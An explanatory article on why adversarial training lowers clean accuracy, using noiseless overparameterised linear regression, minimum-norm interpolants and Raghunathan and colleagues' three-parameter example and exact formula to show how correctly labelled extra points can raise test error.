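# Noiseless linear regression as a model of adversarial training

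## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy on ordinary inputs

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. During training, an algorithm searches near each input for a version on which the model does badly, and the model then trains on that version with the original label. This improves resistance, but in most published image classifiers it has also come with lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. To find out why, theorists have studied linear regression with exactly correct labels, a problem they can solve on paper. Because these labels contain no random error, any loss of accuracy must come from the altered inputs added in training and the way the model fits them.

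### Attacks and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In a photograph, the change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that even a linear model is vulnerable if its input has many coordinates. A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts each of $n$ coordinates by $\epsilon$ in the damaging direction, the output moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.5$, the output moves by 5. They tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on the attacked ones.

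As a remedy, they used an early practical form of adversarial training. They trained neural networks on an equal mix of the loss on original digits and the loss on attacked digits, and computed fresh attacks as the network changed. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Random noise of the same size was nearly useless as a substitute, since networks trained with it still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the attacked digits, depending on the noise. Adversarial training also reduced error on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one network and from 1.14% to about 0.78% in a larger one, so at this stage robustness did not seem to reduce accuracy on ordinary digits.

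Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the method as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x$ is an input, $y$ is its label, and $L$ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes $\delta$ that the attacker may make. In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that gives a fixed model the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

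For a neural network, nobody can solve either problem exactly, so training alternates between rough solutions of both. The attack, called projected gradient descent, starts from a random allowed change to an image, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and moves back inside $S$ whenever a step leaves it. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the changed images.

In most experiments $S$ contains every change up to a fixed size, which makes $\delta$ a *norm-ball perturbation*. A typical limit for photographs is 8 brightness levels per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. This definition allows changes that alter the true label. A *consistent perturbation* leaves the true label unchanged. Researchers usually assume that for tiny changes to photographs, every norm-ball perturbation is also consistent. That assumption easily fails in linear regression, because changing the input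 generally changes the true output.

Adversarial training is one kind of *augmentation*, the general term for adding extra labelled inputs, random or worst-case, to a training set. Judging any such method takes two measurements:

$$\text{clean error} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad \text{robust error} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y)\Big]$$

Clean error is the expected error on unperturbed test inputs. Many papers call it "standard error", which means something else in statistics. Robust error is the expected error when an attacker replaces each test input $x$ with the worst perturbed version in the allowed set $T(x)$. The model's prediction is $f_\theta(x)$, and the loss on one example is $\ell$. Robust error is never lower than clean error, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. For classifiers, experimenters mostly report accuracy,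 which is 100% minus the error rate.

### The CIFAR-10 puzzle

The free robustness of the digit experiments did not carry over to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Mądry's group reported in 2017 that a wide neural network reached 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Two years later Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, put the same test results next to the accuracies on the training set:

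| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Clean, training images | 100% | 100% |
| Robust, training images | not given | 100% |

The training results in the bottom half of the table make the top half puzzling. If the network had been too small to classify both the photographs and their perturbed versions, it would have made mistakes on the training images, but it made none. The 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy therefore comes from generalising to new images rather than from fitting the training images. The group's own runs on a smaller network, with weaker attacks, showed nearly the same pattern. Clean training accuracy was always 100%, and training accuracy under attack was above 98% in most cases.

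A perfect score on a finite training set does not prove that some classifier is both accurate and robust on all photographs, and rival explanations of the puzzle start from the possibility that none is. But it does narrow the question. Many settings of the network's parameters fit the training photographs perfectly, and adversarial training ended at one that did worse on new photographs than the one ordinary training reached. This happened even though the extra images had correct labels, as far as anyone could tell, and one would expect more correct information to help. It did help on MNIST, where Raghunathan and colleagues found lower clean test error after adversarial training, with the largest benefit when training data were scarce.

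Robust classifiers are still less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. For CIFAR-10 with the 8-level attack, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a related architecture. The pairs are not controlled, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources and had to substitute a related architecture for many models. The substitutions do not seem to create the gap, since it is 7.9 points among the 41 exact matches. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and its most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on harmless inputs as a frequent consequence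 of robustness.

### Linear regression with exact labels

With a deep network it is hard to say why training ends at one perfect fit and not another. In linear regression there is an exact answer. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, therefore moved the question there. An input is a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and its label is

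$$y = x^\top \theta^\star = x_1\theta^\star_1 + \dots + x_d\theta^\star_d$$

for some unknown true parameter vector $\theta^\star$. The labels are *noiseless*: they equal the true function of the input exactly. A model with parameters $\theta$ predicts $x^\top\theta$, and its loss is the squared difference between prediction and label. The clean error then has a compact form:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\theta - x^\top\theta^\star)^2\big] = (\theta-\theta^\star)^\top \Sigma\, (\theta-\theta^\star), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

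The *population covariance* $\Sigma$ determines how much a mistake in each parameter direction adds to the clean error. Suppose the coordinates of the input are uncorrelated with mean zero. Then $\Sigma$ is diagonal, with entries $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$, where $\lambda_i$ is the average of $x_i^2$, and the clean error is the sum of $\lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta^\star_i)^2$. The same mistake in $\theta_i$ therefore adds more to the clean error when $x_i$ varies more widely, and even a large mistake adds very little when $x_i$ is almost always close to zero.

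Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training inputs, and let $y$ be the vector of their labels. A parameter vector $\theta$ fits the training data perfectly when $X\theta = y$. An *overparameterised* model has more parameters than training points, so infinitely many $\theta$ satisfy this equation. Any two of them differ by a vector $v$ with $Xv = 0$, and the set of all such vectors is the *null space* of $X$. Adding one of these vectors to $\theta$ changes no prediction on the training set, but it can change predictions on new inputs a great deal.

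The *minimum-norm interpolant* is the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\theta_1^2 + \dots + \theta_d^2}$. For example, suppose the true parameter vector is $\theta^\star = (3, 1)$ and the only training input is $x = (1, 2)$, so the label is $3 + 2 = 5$. Every $\theta$ on the line $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2 = 5$ fits perfectly. The point on that line closest to the origin is $\hat\theta = (1, 2)$, with length $\sqrt 5 \approx 2.24$, while the true vector has length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. The difference $\hat\theta - \theta^\star = (-2, 1)$ lies in the null space, since $-2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 0$.

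The clean error caused by this miss depends on $\Sigma$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, it is $4 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 10 = 14$. Swapping the two values raises it to $4 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot 1 = 41$. The fitted vector is $(1, 2)$ in both cases because the minimum-norm rule does not use $\Sigma$.

### Why gradient descent finds the shortest fit

The minimum-norm interpolant would be an arbitrary choice if it were only a convenience for proofs. It is also where ordinary training ends up. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm behind neural networks, repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For squared loss the update is

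$$\theta^{(k)} = \theta^{(k-1)} + t\,X^\top\big(y - X\theta^{(k-1)}\big)$$

with step size $t$. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that, from a start at zero and with small enough steps, these updates converge to the minimum-norm interpolant. Each update adds some combination of the training inputs to $\theta$. A run that starts at zero can therefore never leave the set of such combinations. Exactly one perfect fit belongs to that set, and it is the shortest one, since any other perfect fit has an additional null-space component that only makes it longer.

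In the two-parameter example with $t = 0.1$, the first step goes from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5, 1)$, the second to $(0.75, 1.5)$, and the third to $(0.875, 1.75)$. Each step halves the remaining gap to the limit, $(1, 2)$.

The result of gradient descent depends on its starting point because, as *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out, gradient descent does not change the null-space component of the initial parameters. The same run started at $(2, -1)$ ends at the true parameters, $(3, 1)$, but only because the starting point already contained the null-space component, which the data could not supply. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one example or a small batch at a time, behaves the same way. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that with noiseless data and small steps it converges to the perfect fit nearest its starting point.

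Such a preference for one solution among those that fit the data is called the training method's *inductive bias*. In the noiseless linear model, this bias accounts for all of the clean error. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the null space of $X$, which keeps only the part of a vector lying in that space. The minimum-norm interpolant matches $\theta^\star$ in every direction that the training inputs span and is zero in the rest, so it misses exactly $\Pi\theta^\star$, and its clean error is $(\Pi\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma\,(\Pi\theta^\star)$. Hastie and colleagues also include a term for label noise, which is zero here. They show that for independent Gaussian inputs with $\Sigma$ equal to the identity matrix, the average clean error is $\|\theta^\star\|^2(1 - n/d)$. With 200 training points and 1,000 parameters, this average is 80% of the error from always predicting zero, even though the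 labels have no noise and the model fits them exactly.

The CIFAR-10 comparison has an exact counterpart in linear regression. Raghunathan and colleagues call the minimum-norm interpolant of the original data the *standard estimator*, and the minimum-norm interpolant of the original data plus correctly labelled extra points the *augmented estimator*. Both fit the original data perfectly, so any difference in their clean error arises because the extra points change which perfect fit is chosen.

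### Curves from a linear model

The model only has to be linear in its parameters. It may first turn its input $x$ into a fixed list of features $\phi(x)$ and then take a weighted sum of them. For a single number $t$, weighted sums of the features $1, t, t^2, t^3$ give every cubic curve, using four parameters. The algebra above still holds with $\phi(x)$ in place of $x$. The 2019 study of CIFAR-10 also contains a regression problem of this type, in which the true function is a staircase. The model is a cubic spline, a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly, and it has $3s+2$ features for a staircase with $s$ steps. Splines are usually fitted with a penalty on how sharply the curve bends rather than on the length of the parameter vector, but a suitable rotation and rescaling of the features converts the first penalty into the second.

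The result about gradient descent also holds for kernel models, according to *Fit without fear* (2021). These are linear models on a very large, sometimes infinite, list of features. Some neural networks come close to this form. If a network has so many parameters that training barely changes them, its output is approximately linear in those changes, and the features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter at the start of training. Hastie and colleagues use this "lazy" regime to connect linear regression with deep learning, but they state that it requires the features to stay fixed, whereas networks generally learn their features during training.

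## What the assumptions of noiseless labels and a linear model rule out

Researchers have proposed four other explanations for the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks: no classifier can be both accurate and robust on the task; such a classifier exists, but the networks in use are too simple to represent it; training stops at a poor solution; or the network fits errors in the labels. In a real network, all four could act at once. The assumptions of the noiseless linear model rule them out, so if extra perturbed inputs still raise the clean error in that model, there must be another cause.

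### Tasks where no classifier is both accurate and robust

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a task in which accuracy and robustness conflict even with unlimited data. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time and its negative otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Because $\eta$ is small, each of these features alone barely predicts the label.

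With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the average of the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average then matches the label only about 0.1% of the time. A shift of 0.06 is too small to change the sign of the first feature, which is $\pm1$, but that sign matches the label only 95% of the time.

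No combination of the features avoids this. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if $x_1$ is right with probability $p$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$. For $p = 0.95$ the limit is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because $x_1$ is wrong on 5% of clean inputs, where only the weak features indicate the correct label. A classifier with 1% total error can misclassify at most a fifth of these inputs, so it must follow the weak features on at least 80% of them. The attack makes 95% of all inputs look like these, but with $x_1$ right and the weak features wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features on at least 80% of them, so it gets at most 20% of them right, which is 19% of all inputs.

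*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width $\epsilon$ whose labels alternate. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a clean error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because an attacker who can move any input by $\epsilon$ can always reach a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%.

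Raghunathan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that in both tasks the perturbation can change the best possible predictor's answer. Under the first task's distribution, an attacked input almost certainly belongs to the other class. The noiseless linear model allows only consistent perturbations, which cannot change that answer, so the true parameter vector $\theta^\star$ has zero clean error and zero robust error.

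### Consistency in a linear model

The true output at a perturbed input $x+\delta$ is $x^\top\theta^\star + \delta^\top\theta^\star$. The label therefore stays the same exactly when

$$\delta^\top\theta^\star = 0,$$

which means that the perturbation must be orthogonal to the true parameter vector. In the earlier example, $\theta^\star = (3,1)$ and the training input $(1,2)$ has the label 5. The change $\delta = (0.1, -0.3)$ is consistent, since the perturbed input $(1.1, 1.7)$ has the output $3.3 + 1.7 = 5$.

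A change to the input that leaves the label unchanged can still contain new information. The standard estimator, $(1,2)$, predicts $1.1 + 3.4 = 4.5$ at the perturbed input, which is 0.5 too low. The perturbation $\delta$ is the sum of a part along the training input, $(-0.1,-0.2)$, which lowers the true output by 0.5, and a part in the null space, $(0.2,-0.1)$, which raises it by 0.5. The standard estimator is zero in the null space, so its prediction changes only with the first part.

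Raghunathan and colleagues show in an appendix to their 2020 paper that a consistent perturbation can have any null-space component, because one can choose the rest of the perturbation to cancel its effect on the label. This works as long as $\theta^\star$ has a non-zero component in the span of the training data. (The appendix states this condition for the null-space component of $\theta^\star$, which seems to be a slip.) Consistent perturbations can therefore point in directions that the training data do not cover, and fitting them changes the model in those directions. The extra point $(1.1,1.7)$ determines $\theta^\star$ when there are only two parameters, but with more parameters an extra point adds just one constraint, and Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the clean error can then rise.

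In this setting, unlike in network training, the size of a perturbation doesn't affect the solution. Fitting both $x$ and $x+\delta$ exactly forces $\delta^\top\theta = 0$, and a perturbation a thousand times smaller in the same direction imposes the same constraint. Gradient descent would need roughly a million times as many steps to satisfy the constraint with the smaller perturbation, but this doesn't change the minimum-norm interpolant, which is the limit after unlimited training.

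### Models that are too simple

A linear model may be unable to represent an accurate and robust classifier even where one exists. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) gives an example. Each of $n$ coordinates equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability 0.51 and has the opposite sign with probability 0.49. The attacker may shift every coordinate by up to 0.5. With $n = 100{,}000$, the sum of the coordinates averages 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost always right. But the attacker can move the sum by 50,000. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of every linear classifier stays above some fixed level, however large $n$ is. A slightly more complex classifier can withstand the attack by rounding each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$, which undoes the shift, and then taking the sign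 of the sum.

The difference in complexity can also be enormous. In Nakkiran's second example, one coordinate contains a faint copy of the label that an attacker can erase. The other coordinates still determine the label, but computing it from them takes exponential time.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, made a similar argument four years earlier. In their example, every image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line, and the images with vertical lines are slightly brighter. A linear classifier cannot detect the direction of the line, but it can classify every image correctly from the total brightness, so a tiny change in brightness fools it. For images of two by two pixels, they show that a quadratic classifier can detect the direction, and that fooling it takes a clearly visible change to the line. The 2020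 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues groups this work with that of Tsipras and Zhang, as a case in which no classifier is both accurate and robust. Their work fits better here, because Fawzi and colleagues derive their limits for linear and quadratic classifiers and attribute them to the classifiers' lack of flexibility.

Linear regression avoids this problem, even though linear classifiers fail in these examples, because the true function is also linear, so $\theta^\star$ is among the parameter vectors that training could choose. The evidence that neural networks avoid it is weaker. Raghunathan and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random labels, which makes a lack of capacity unlikely. But fitting a training set does not prove that a network can be robust on new photographs.

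### Training that stops at a poor solution

Adversarial training searches approximately for both the attack and the parameters, and either search can go wrong. There is some evidence that this has affected published results. Tsipras and colleagues reported that adversarial training on the full MNIST training set lowered clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the clean accuracy of their own MNIST networks, and attributed the difference to a starting point that made their optimisation work better.

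In their staircase regression, adversarial training had higher clean error than ordinary training when data were scarce, even after they tuned the strength of the smoothness penalty separately for each to minimise its test error. Optimisation difficulties cannot explain this. Each input has only three allowed versions, so finding the worst one is trivial, and the loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in poor local minima. But the staircase labels contained random noise, which could still explain the higher error. The minimum-norm analysis of 2020 removes the noise as well, and an exact formula gives both of its estimators.

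### Errors in the labels

Networks trained for long enough also fit wrong labels. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on a set of human annotations for CIFAR-10, 40.2% of which were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the models reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels. Adversarial training might make such errors more harmful, because the model fits each wrong label at several nearby points.

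Linear regression shows exactly how much clean error this produces. Suppose the training labels are $y = X\theta^\star + e$, where the entries of $e$ are independent random errors with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The minimum-norm interpolant is $\hat\theta = X^+y$, where $X^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$, the matrix that turns a list of labels into the shortest parameter vector that fits them. Since $X^+X\theta^\star$ is the part of $\theta^\star$ that the training inputs span,

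$$\hat\theta - \theta^\star = X^+X\theta^\star + X^+e - \theta^\star = -\Pi\theta^\star + X^+e,$$

where $\Pi$ is again the projection onto the null space. Substituting this difference into the formula for clean error, still measured against the true function, gives a term in $\Pi\theta^\star$, a term in $e$, and a cross term that averages to zero because $e$ has mean zero. With $\mathbb{E}[ee^\top] = \sigma^2 I$ and $X^+(X^+)^\top = (X^\top X)^+$, the average over the label errors is

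$$\mathbb{E}_e[\text{clean error}] = \underbrace{(\Pi\theta^\star)^\top\Sigma\,(\Pi\theta^\star)}_{\text{bias}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,(X^\top X)^+\big)}_{\text{noise}}$$

Here $\mathrm{tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The bias term comes from directions that the training inputs do not cover at all. The noise term is large when the inputs barely cover a direction, because fitting a small label error then requires a large change in the parameters.

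In the two-parameter example with $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the bias was 14. If the label error has variance 1, the noise term adds 1.64. For instance, a label of 6 instead of 5 moves the fit from $(1,2)$ to $(1.2, 2.4)$, and the shift of $(0.2, 0.4)$ contributes $0.04 + 10 \cdot 0.16 = 1.64$.

This formula for the noise no longer applies when the training set contains perturbed copies. It assumes independent errors, but a copy has the same label as its original, and so the same error. If we add the copy $(1.1, 1.7)$ to the example, the two points determine both parameters, so the bias is zero. If the two labels had independent errors with variance 1, the noise term would be about 116, because the model would have to change steeply between two nearby inputs to match two different errors. Since both labels have the same error, the noise term is only 0.76. The general expression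 is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma X^+ C (X^+)^\top)$, where $C$ has the entry $\sigma^2$ for every pair of points with the same original (including each point with itself) and zero elsewhere.

The copy reduced the noise term here from 1.64 to 0.76, but with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$ it would have doubled the term from 0.2 to 0.4. When labels are noisy, extra copies change both the bias and the noise term, so we cannot tell from a higher clean error alone which one is responsible. Setting $\sigma = 0$ removes the noise term in either case and leaves only the bias. The perturbations must also be consistent, because a perturbation that changes the true output but keeps the old label creates a wrong label even when the original was exact.

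Other papers have also used the noiseless linear model. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2021) uses an overparameterised version to show that deleting a misleading feature can make predictions worse, again because of inductive bias. *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent under the Noiseless Linear Model* (Berthier, Bach and Gaillard, 2020) studies how fast stochastic gradient descent approaches the true parameters in a single pass through data with noiseless labels.

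### How well CIFAR-10 fits the assumptions

The official labels of CIFAR-10 seem nearly free of errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 275 suspicious labels among the 10,000 test images, and five crowd workers then checked each one. They counted a label as wrong when fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it, which gave 54 errors, or 0.54%. The true rate may be higher, because the workers checked only the flagged images. The same method gave 5.83% on the much larger ImageNet, so the assumption of noiseless labels is less accurate there. The workers reached no majority on 32 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, and it is doubtful that such photographs have one true label.

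Later work does not provide a better figure for CIFAR-10. Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, gave its original labels a score of 0.975 on a sample of 100 images, but their score also penalises an image for lacking a second valid label. The annotations that Li and colleagues used are much noisier, with between 9.0% and 40.2% wrong, depending on which of the annotators' answers one takes for each image. Those percentages are calculated by taking the official labels as correct, so they cannot measure errors in them.

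If the 50,000 training labels have the same error rate as the test labels, about 270 of them are wrong. That seems too few to explain a 7.9-point loss in clean accuracy, but they could still do harm under adversarial training. The noiseless model can show whether a loss is possible without wrong labels, but not how much harm they do.

The argument for the other main assumption, that an accurate and robust predictor exists, is based on human vision. Nakkiran argues, as do Raghunathan and colleagues, that people do not notice the attacker's changes, so a person classifies the altered photograph as well as the original. Tsipras and colleagues object that people score below the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. People might then be like the classifier that relies on $x_1$ in their task. That classifier is robust but cannot exceed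 95% accuracy.

The numbers for CIFAR-10 are compatible with this objection. When Li and colleagues took one randomly chosen annotator's answer for each test image, 5.1% of the answers differed from the official labels. By that measure people are 94.9% accurate, against 95.2% for the ordinarily trained network of 2017. Some annotators were probably careless, so people may be capable of more. Human vision is fairly good evidence that a robust classifier with accuracy near 95% exists, provided that people do as well on attacked photographs, but it is not good evidence for one with 99% accuracy. A robust classifier near 95% would close nearly all of the 7.9-point gap. Human performance is little evidence of whether a network of practical size could represent such a classifier, or learn it from 50,000 small photographs.

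## How correctly labelled extra points can raise test error

Even when the assumptions of the noiseless linear model hold, adding one training point with an exactly correct label can raise the clean error. Raghunathan and colleagues show this in their 2020 paper with a three-parameter example.

### One extra point, three parameters

Let the true parameter vector be $\theta^\star = (1, 0, 1)$, and let $\Sigma$ be diagonal with $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 10$ and any value of $\lambda_3$. A mistake in the second parameter adds ten times as much clean error as the same mistake in the first. The only training point is $(0,0,1)$, with label 1. The attacker may add $t(1,1,-1)$ to any input, for any $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. These perturbations are consistent, because $(1,1,-1)^\top\theta^\star = 1 + 0 - 1 = 0$.

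The training point fixes the third parameter at 1 and gives no information about the other two, so the minimum-norm rule sets them to zero. The standard estimator is therefore $(0,0,1)$. Its first parameter is too low by 1, the other two are correct, and its clean error is 1.

Adversarial training now finds the perturbed version of the training point on which this model has the highest loss. At $(t, t, 1-t)$ the model predicts $1-t$, while the label is still 1, so the loss is $t^2$, which is largest at $t = \pm 1$. Taking $t = 1$ adds the point $(1,1,0)$ with label 1. (Taking $t = -1$ leads to the same fit.) Fitting this point requires the first two parameters to add up to 1, and the shortest vector that does this splits the sum equally, so the augmented estimator is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. No allowed perturbation changes its prediction, so training is finished.

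The extra point correctly determines the sum of the first two parameters but not how to divide it. The true first parameter equals the whole sum and the true second parameter is 0, but the minimum-norm rule splits the sum equally between them. The error in the first parameter falls from 1 to ½, and the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. This halves the squared distance to the true parameters but raises the clean error to $\tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10 = 2.75$.

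| | Standard estimator | Augmented estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | $(0,\,0,\,1)$ | $(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,1)$ |
| Squared parameter error | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clean error | 1 | 2.75 |
| Robust error | about 3.60 | 2.75 |

The robust errors are for Gaussian test inputs with mean zero. On a test input $x$, the standard estimator is wrong by $x_1$. An attacker can increase the size of this error from $|x_1|$ to $|x_1| + 1$, so the robust error is the average of $(|x_1|+1)^2$, which is $1 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi} + 1 \approx 3.60$. The augmented estimator is wrong by half the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The attack shifts both coordinates by the same amount, which leaves this difference unchanged, so the robust error equals the clean error.

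The lower robust error and higher clean error match the pattern on CIFAR-10, but they depend on the values of $\lambda_2$ and $t$. The augmented estimator's clean error is $(1+\lambda_2)/4$, so the extra point raises clean error only if $\lambda_2$ is above 3. If $\lambda_2$ is above about 13.4, the extra point raises robust error as well. It also raises robust error if $\lambda_2$ stays at 10 and the attacker is limited to values of $t$ below about 0.75, because a weaker attack increases the standard estimator's error less, while the augmented estimator stays the same.

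Whether the extra point raises the clean error also depends on the true parameters. Suppose the second parameter is 0.5 instead of 0, and the third is 1.5 so that the perturbations remain consistent. An equal split between the first two parameters is now closer to the truth, and the extra point lowers the clean error from 3.5 to 0.69. With the first parameter at 1 and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the extra point raises the clean error when the second parameter is between $-1$ and about 0.24.

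### The same example with label noise

Suppose now that the training label is $1 + e$, where the random error $e$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The perturbed copy shares this error, and the two fits become

$$(0,\; 0,\; 1+e) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big(\tfrac{1+e}{2},\; \tfrac{1+e}{2},\; 1+e\big).$$

Averaged over $e$, the clean error is $1 + \lambda_3\sigma^2$ for the standard estimator and $2.75 + 2.75\sigma^2 + \lambda_3\sigma^2$ for the augmented one. Augmentation adds 1.75 by changing the fit and $2.75\sigma^2$ through noise. The noise term grows because, with augmentation, the label error affects the first two parameters as well as the third.

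The two effects can also have opposite signs. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the extra point lowers the bias from 1 to 0.5 but adds $0.5\sigma^2$ of noise. If $\sigma^2$ is above 1, the clean error rises even though the extra point improves the choice of fit.

### An exact formula for the change

Raghunathan and colleagues derive the change in clean error for any original data and any correctly labelled extra points. The extra points do not have to be perturbations. As before, let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the null space of the original training inputs. Let $\Pi_{\text{aug}}$ be the projection onto the null space of the original and extra inputs together. Define

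$$w = \Pi_{\text{aug}}\theta^\star, \qquad v = \Pi\theta^\star - \Pi_{\text{aug}}\theta^\star.$$

Their Theorem 1 is then

$$\text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - \text{clean error}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Each estimator misses the null-space part of $\theta^\star$, which is $w$ for the augmented estimator and $\Pi\theta^\star = v + w$ for the standard one. Their clean errors are $w^\top\Sigma w$ and

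$$(v+w)^\top\Sigma\,(v+w) = v^\top\Sigma v + 2\,w^\top\Sigma v + w^\top\Sigma w.$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels $w^\top\Sigma w$ and leaves the formula.

Since $\hat\theta_{\text{std}} = \theta^\star - v - w$ and $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}} = \theta^\star - w$, adding the extra points changes the fit by $v$, and $w$ is the part of $\theta^\star$ still missing from the fit. The two vectors are orthogonal because $w$ lies in the smaller null space and $v$ is what remains of $\Pi\theta^\star$ after subtracting its projection onto that space. The squared parameter error therefore falls by $\|v\|^2$, so correctly labelled extra points never move the fit further from $\theta^\star$ in Euclidean distance.

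The clean error is different because of the second term. The first term, $v^\top\Sigma v$, is never negative and measures the benefit of learning $v$. The second can have either sign. In the example,

$$v = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0), \quad w = (\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, 0), \quad v^\top\Sigma v = 2.75, \quad 2\,w^\top\Sigma v = 2\,(\tfrac14 - \tfrac{10}{4}) = -4.5,$$

and the sum is $-1.75$, which matches the rise from 1 to 2.75. Before augmentation the model was missing both $v$ and $w$, and in the second coordinate the two cancelled. The extra point supplied $v$ alone, which left the error from $w$ exposed in the coordinate where errors are most expensive.

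The staircase regression behaves in a similar way, with local corrections that spoil the curve's overall direction.

The formula is exact for any given data, but it does not give the probability that extra points will raise the clean error on a real training set. It also applies when the attack is not a worst case, and even an ordinary new example with a correct label can raise the clean error.

### When extra points are safe

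The extra points raise test error only if $w^\top\Sigma v$ is negative and large enough in magnitude to outweigh their benefit. Raghunathan and colleagues give three conditions under which this cannot happen.

If $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the clean error weights every direction equally, as the minimum-norm rule does. Then $w^\top\Sigma v$ is a multiple of $w^\top v$, which is zero, so only the benefit remains. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore attribute the harm to a mismatch between the model's inductive bias and the distribution of the inputs. Robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled inputs, corrects this mismatch and so removes the harm in the example.

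Extra points are also safe if they and the original data together span the whole space. No direction is then missing from the data, so $w = 0$ and the clean error is zero.

The third condition applies to a single extra point $x_{\text{ext}}$, which is safe for every $\theta^\star$ if its null-space projection $\Pi x_{\text{ext}}$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that $\Sigma$ only rescales it. Since $v$ is a multiple of this projection, $\Sigma v$ is a multiple of $v$, and again $w^\top\Sigma v = 0$. In the example, the projection is $(1,1,0)$, which combines a direction of variance 1 with one of variance 10, so the condition fails.

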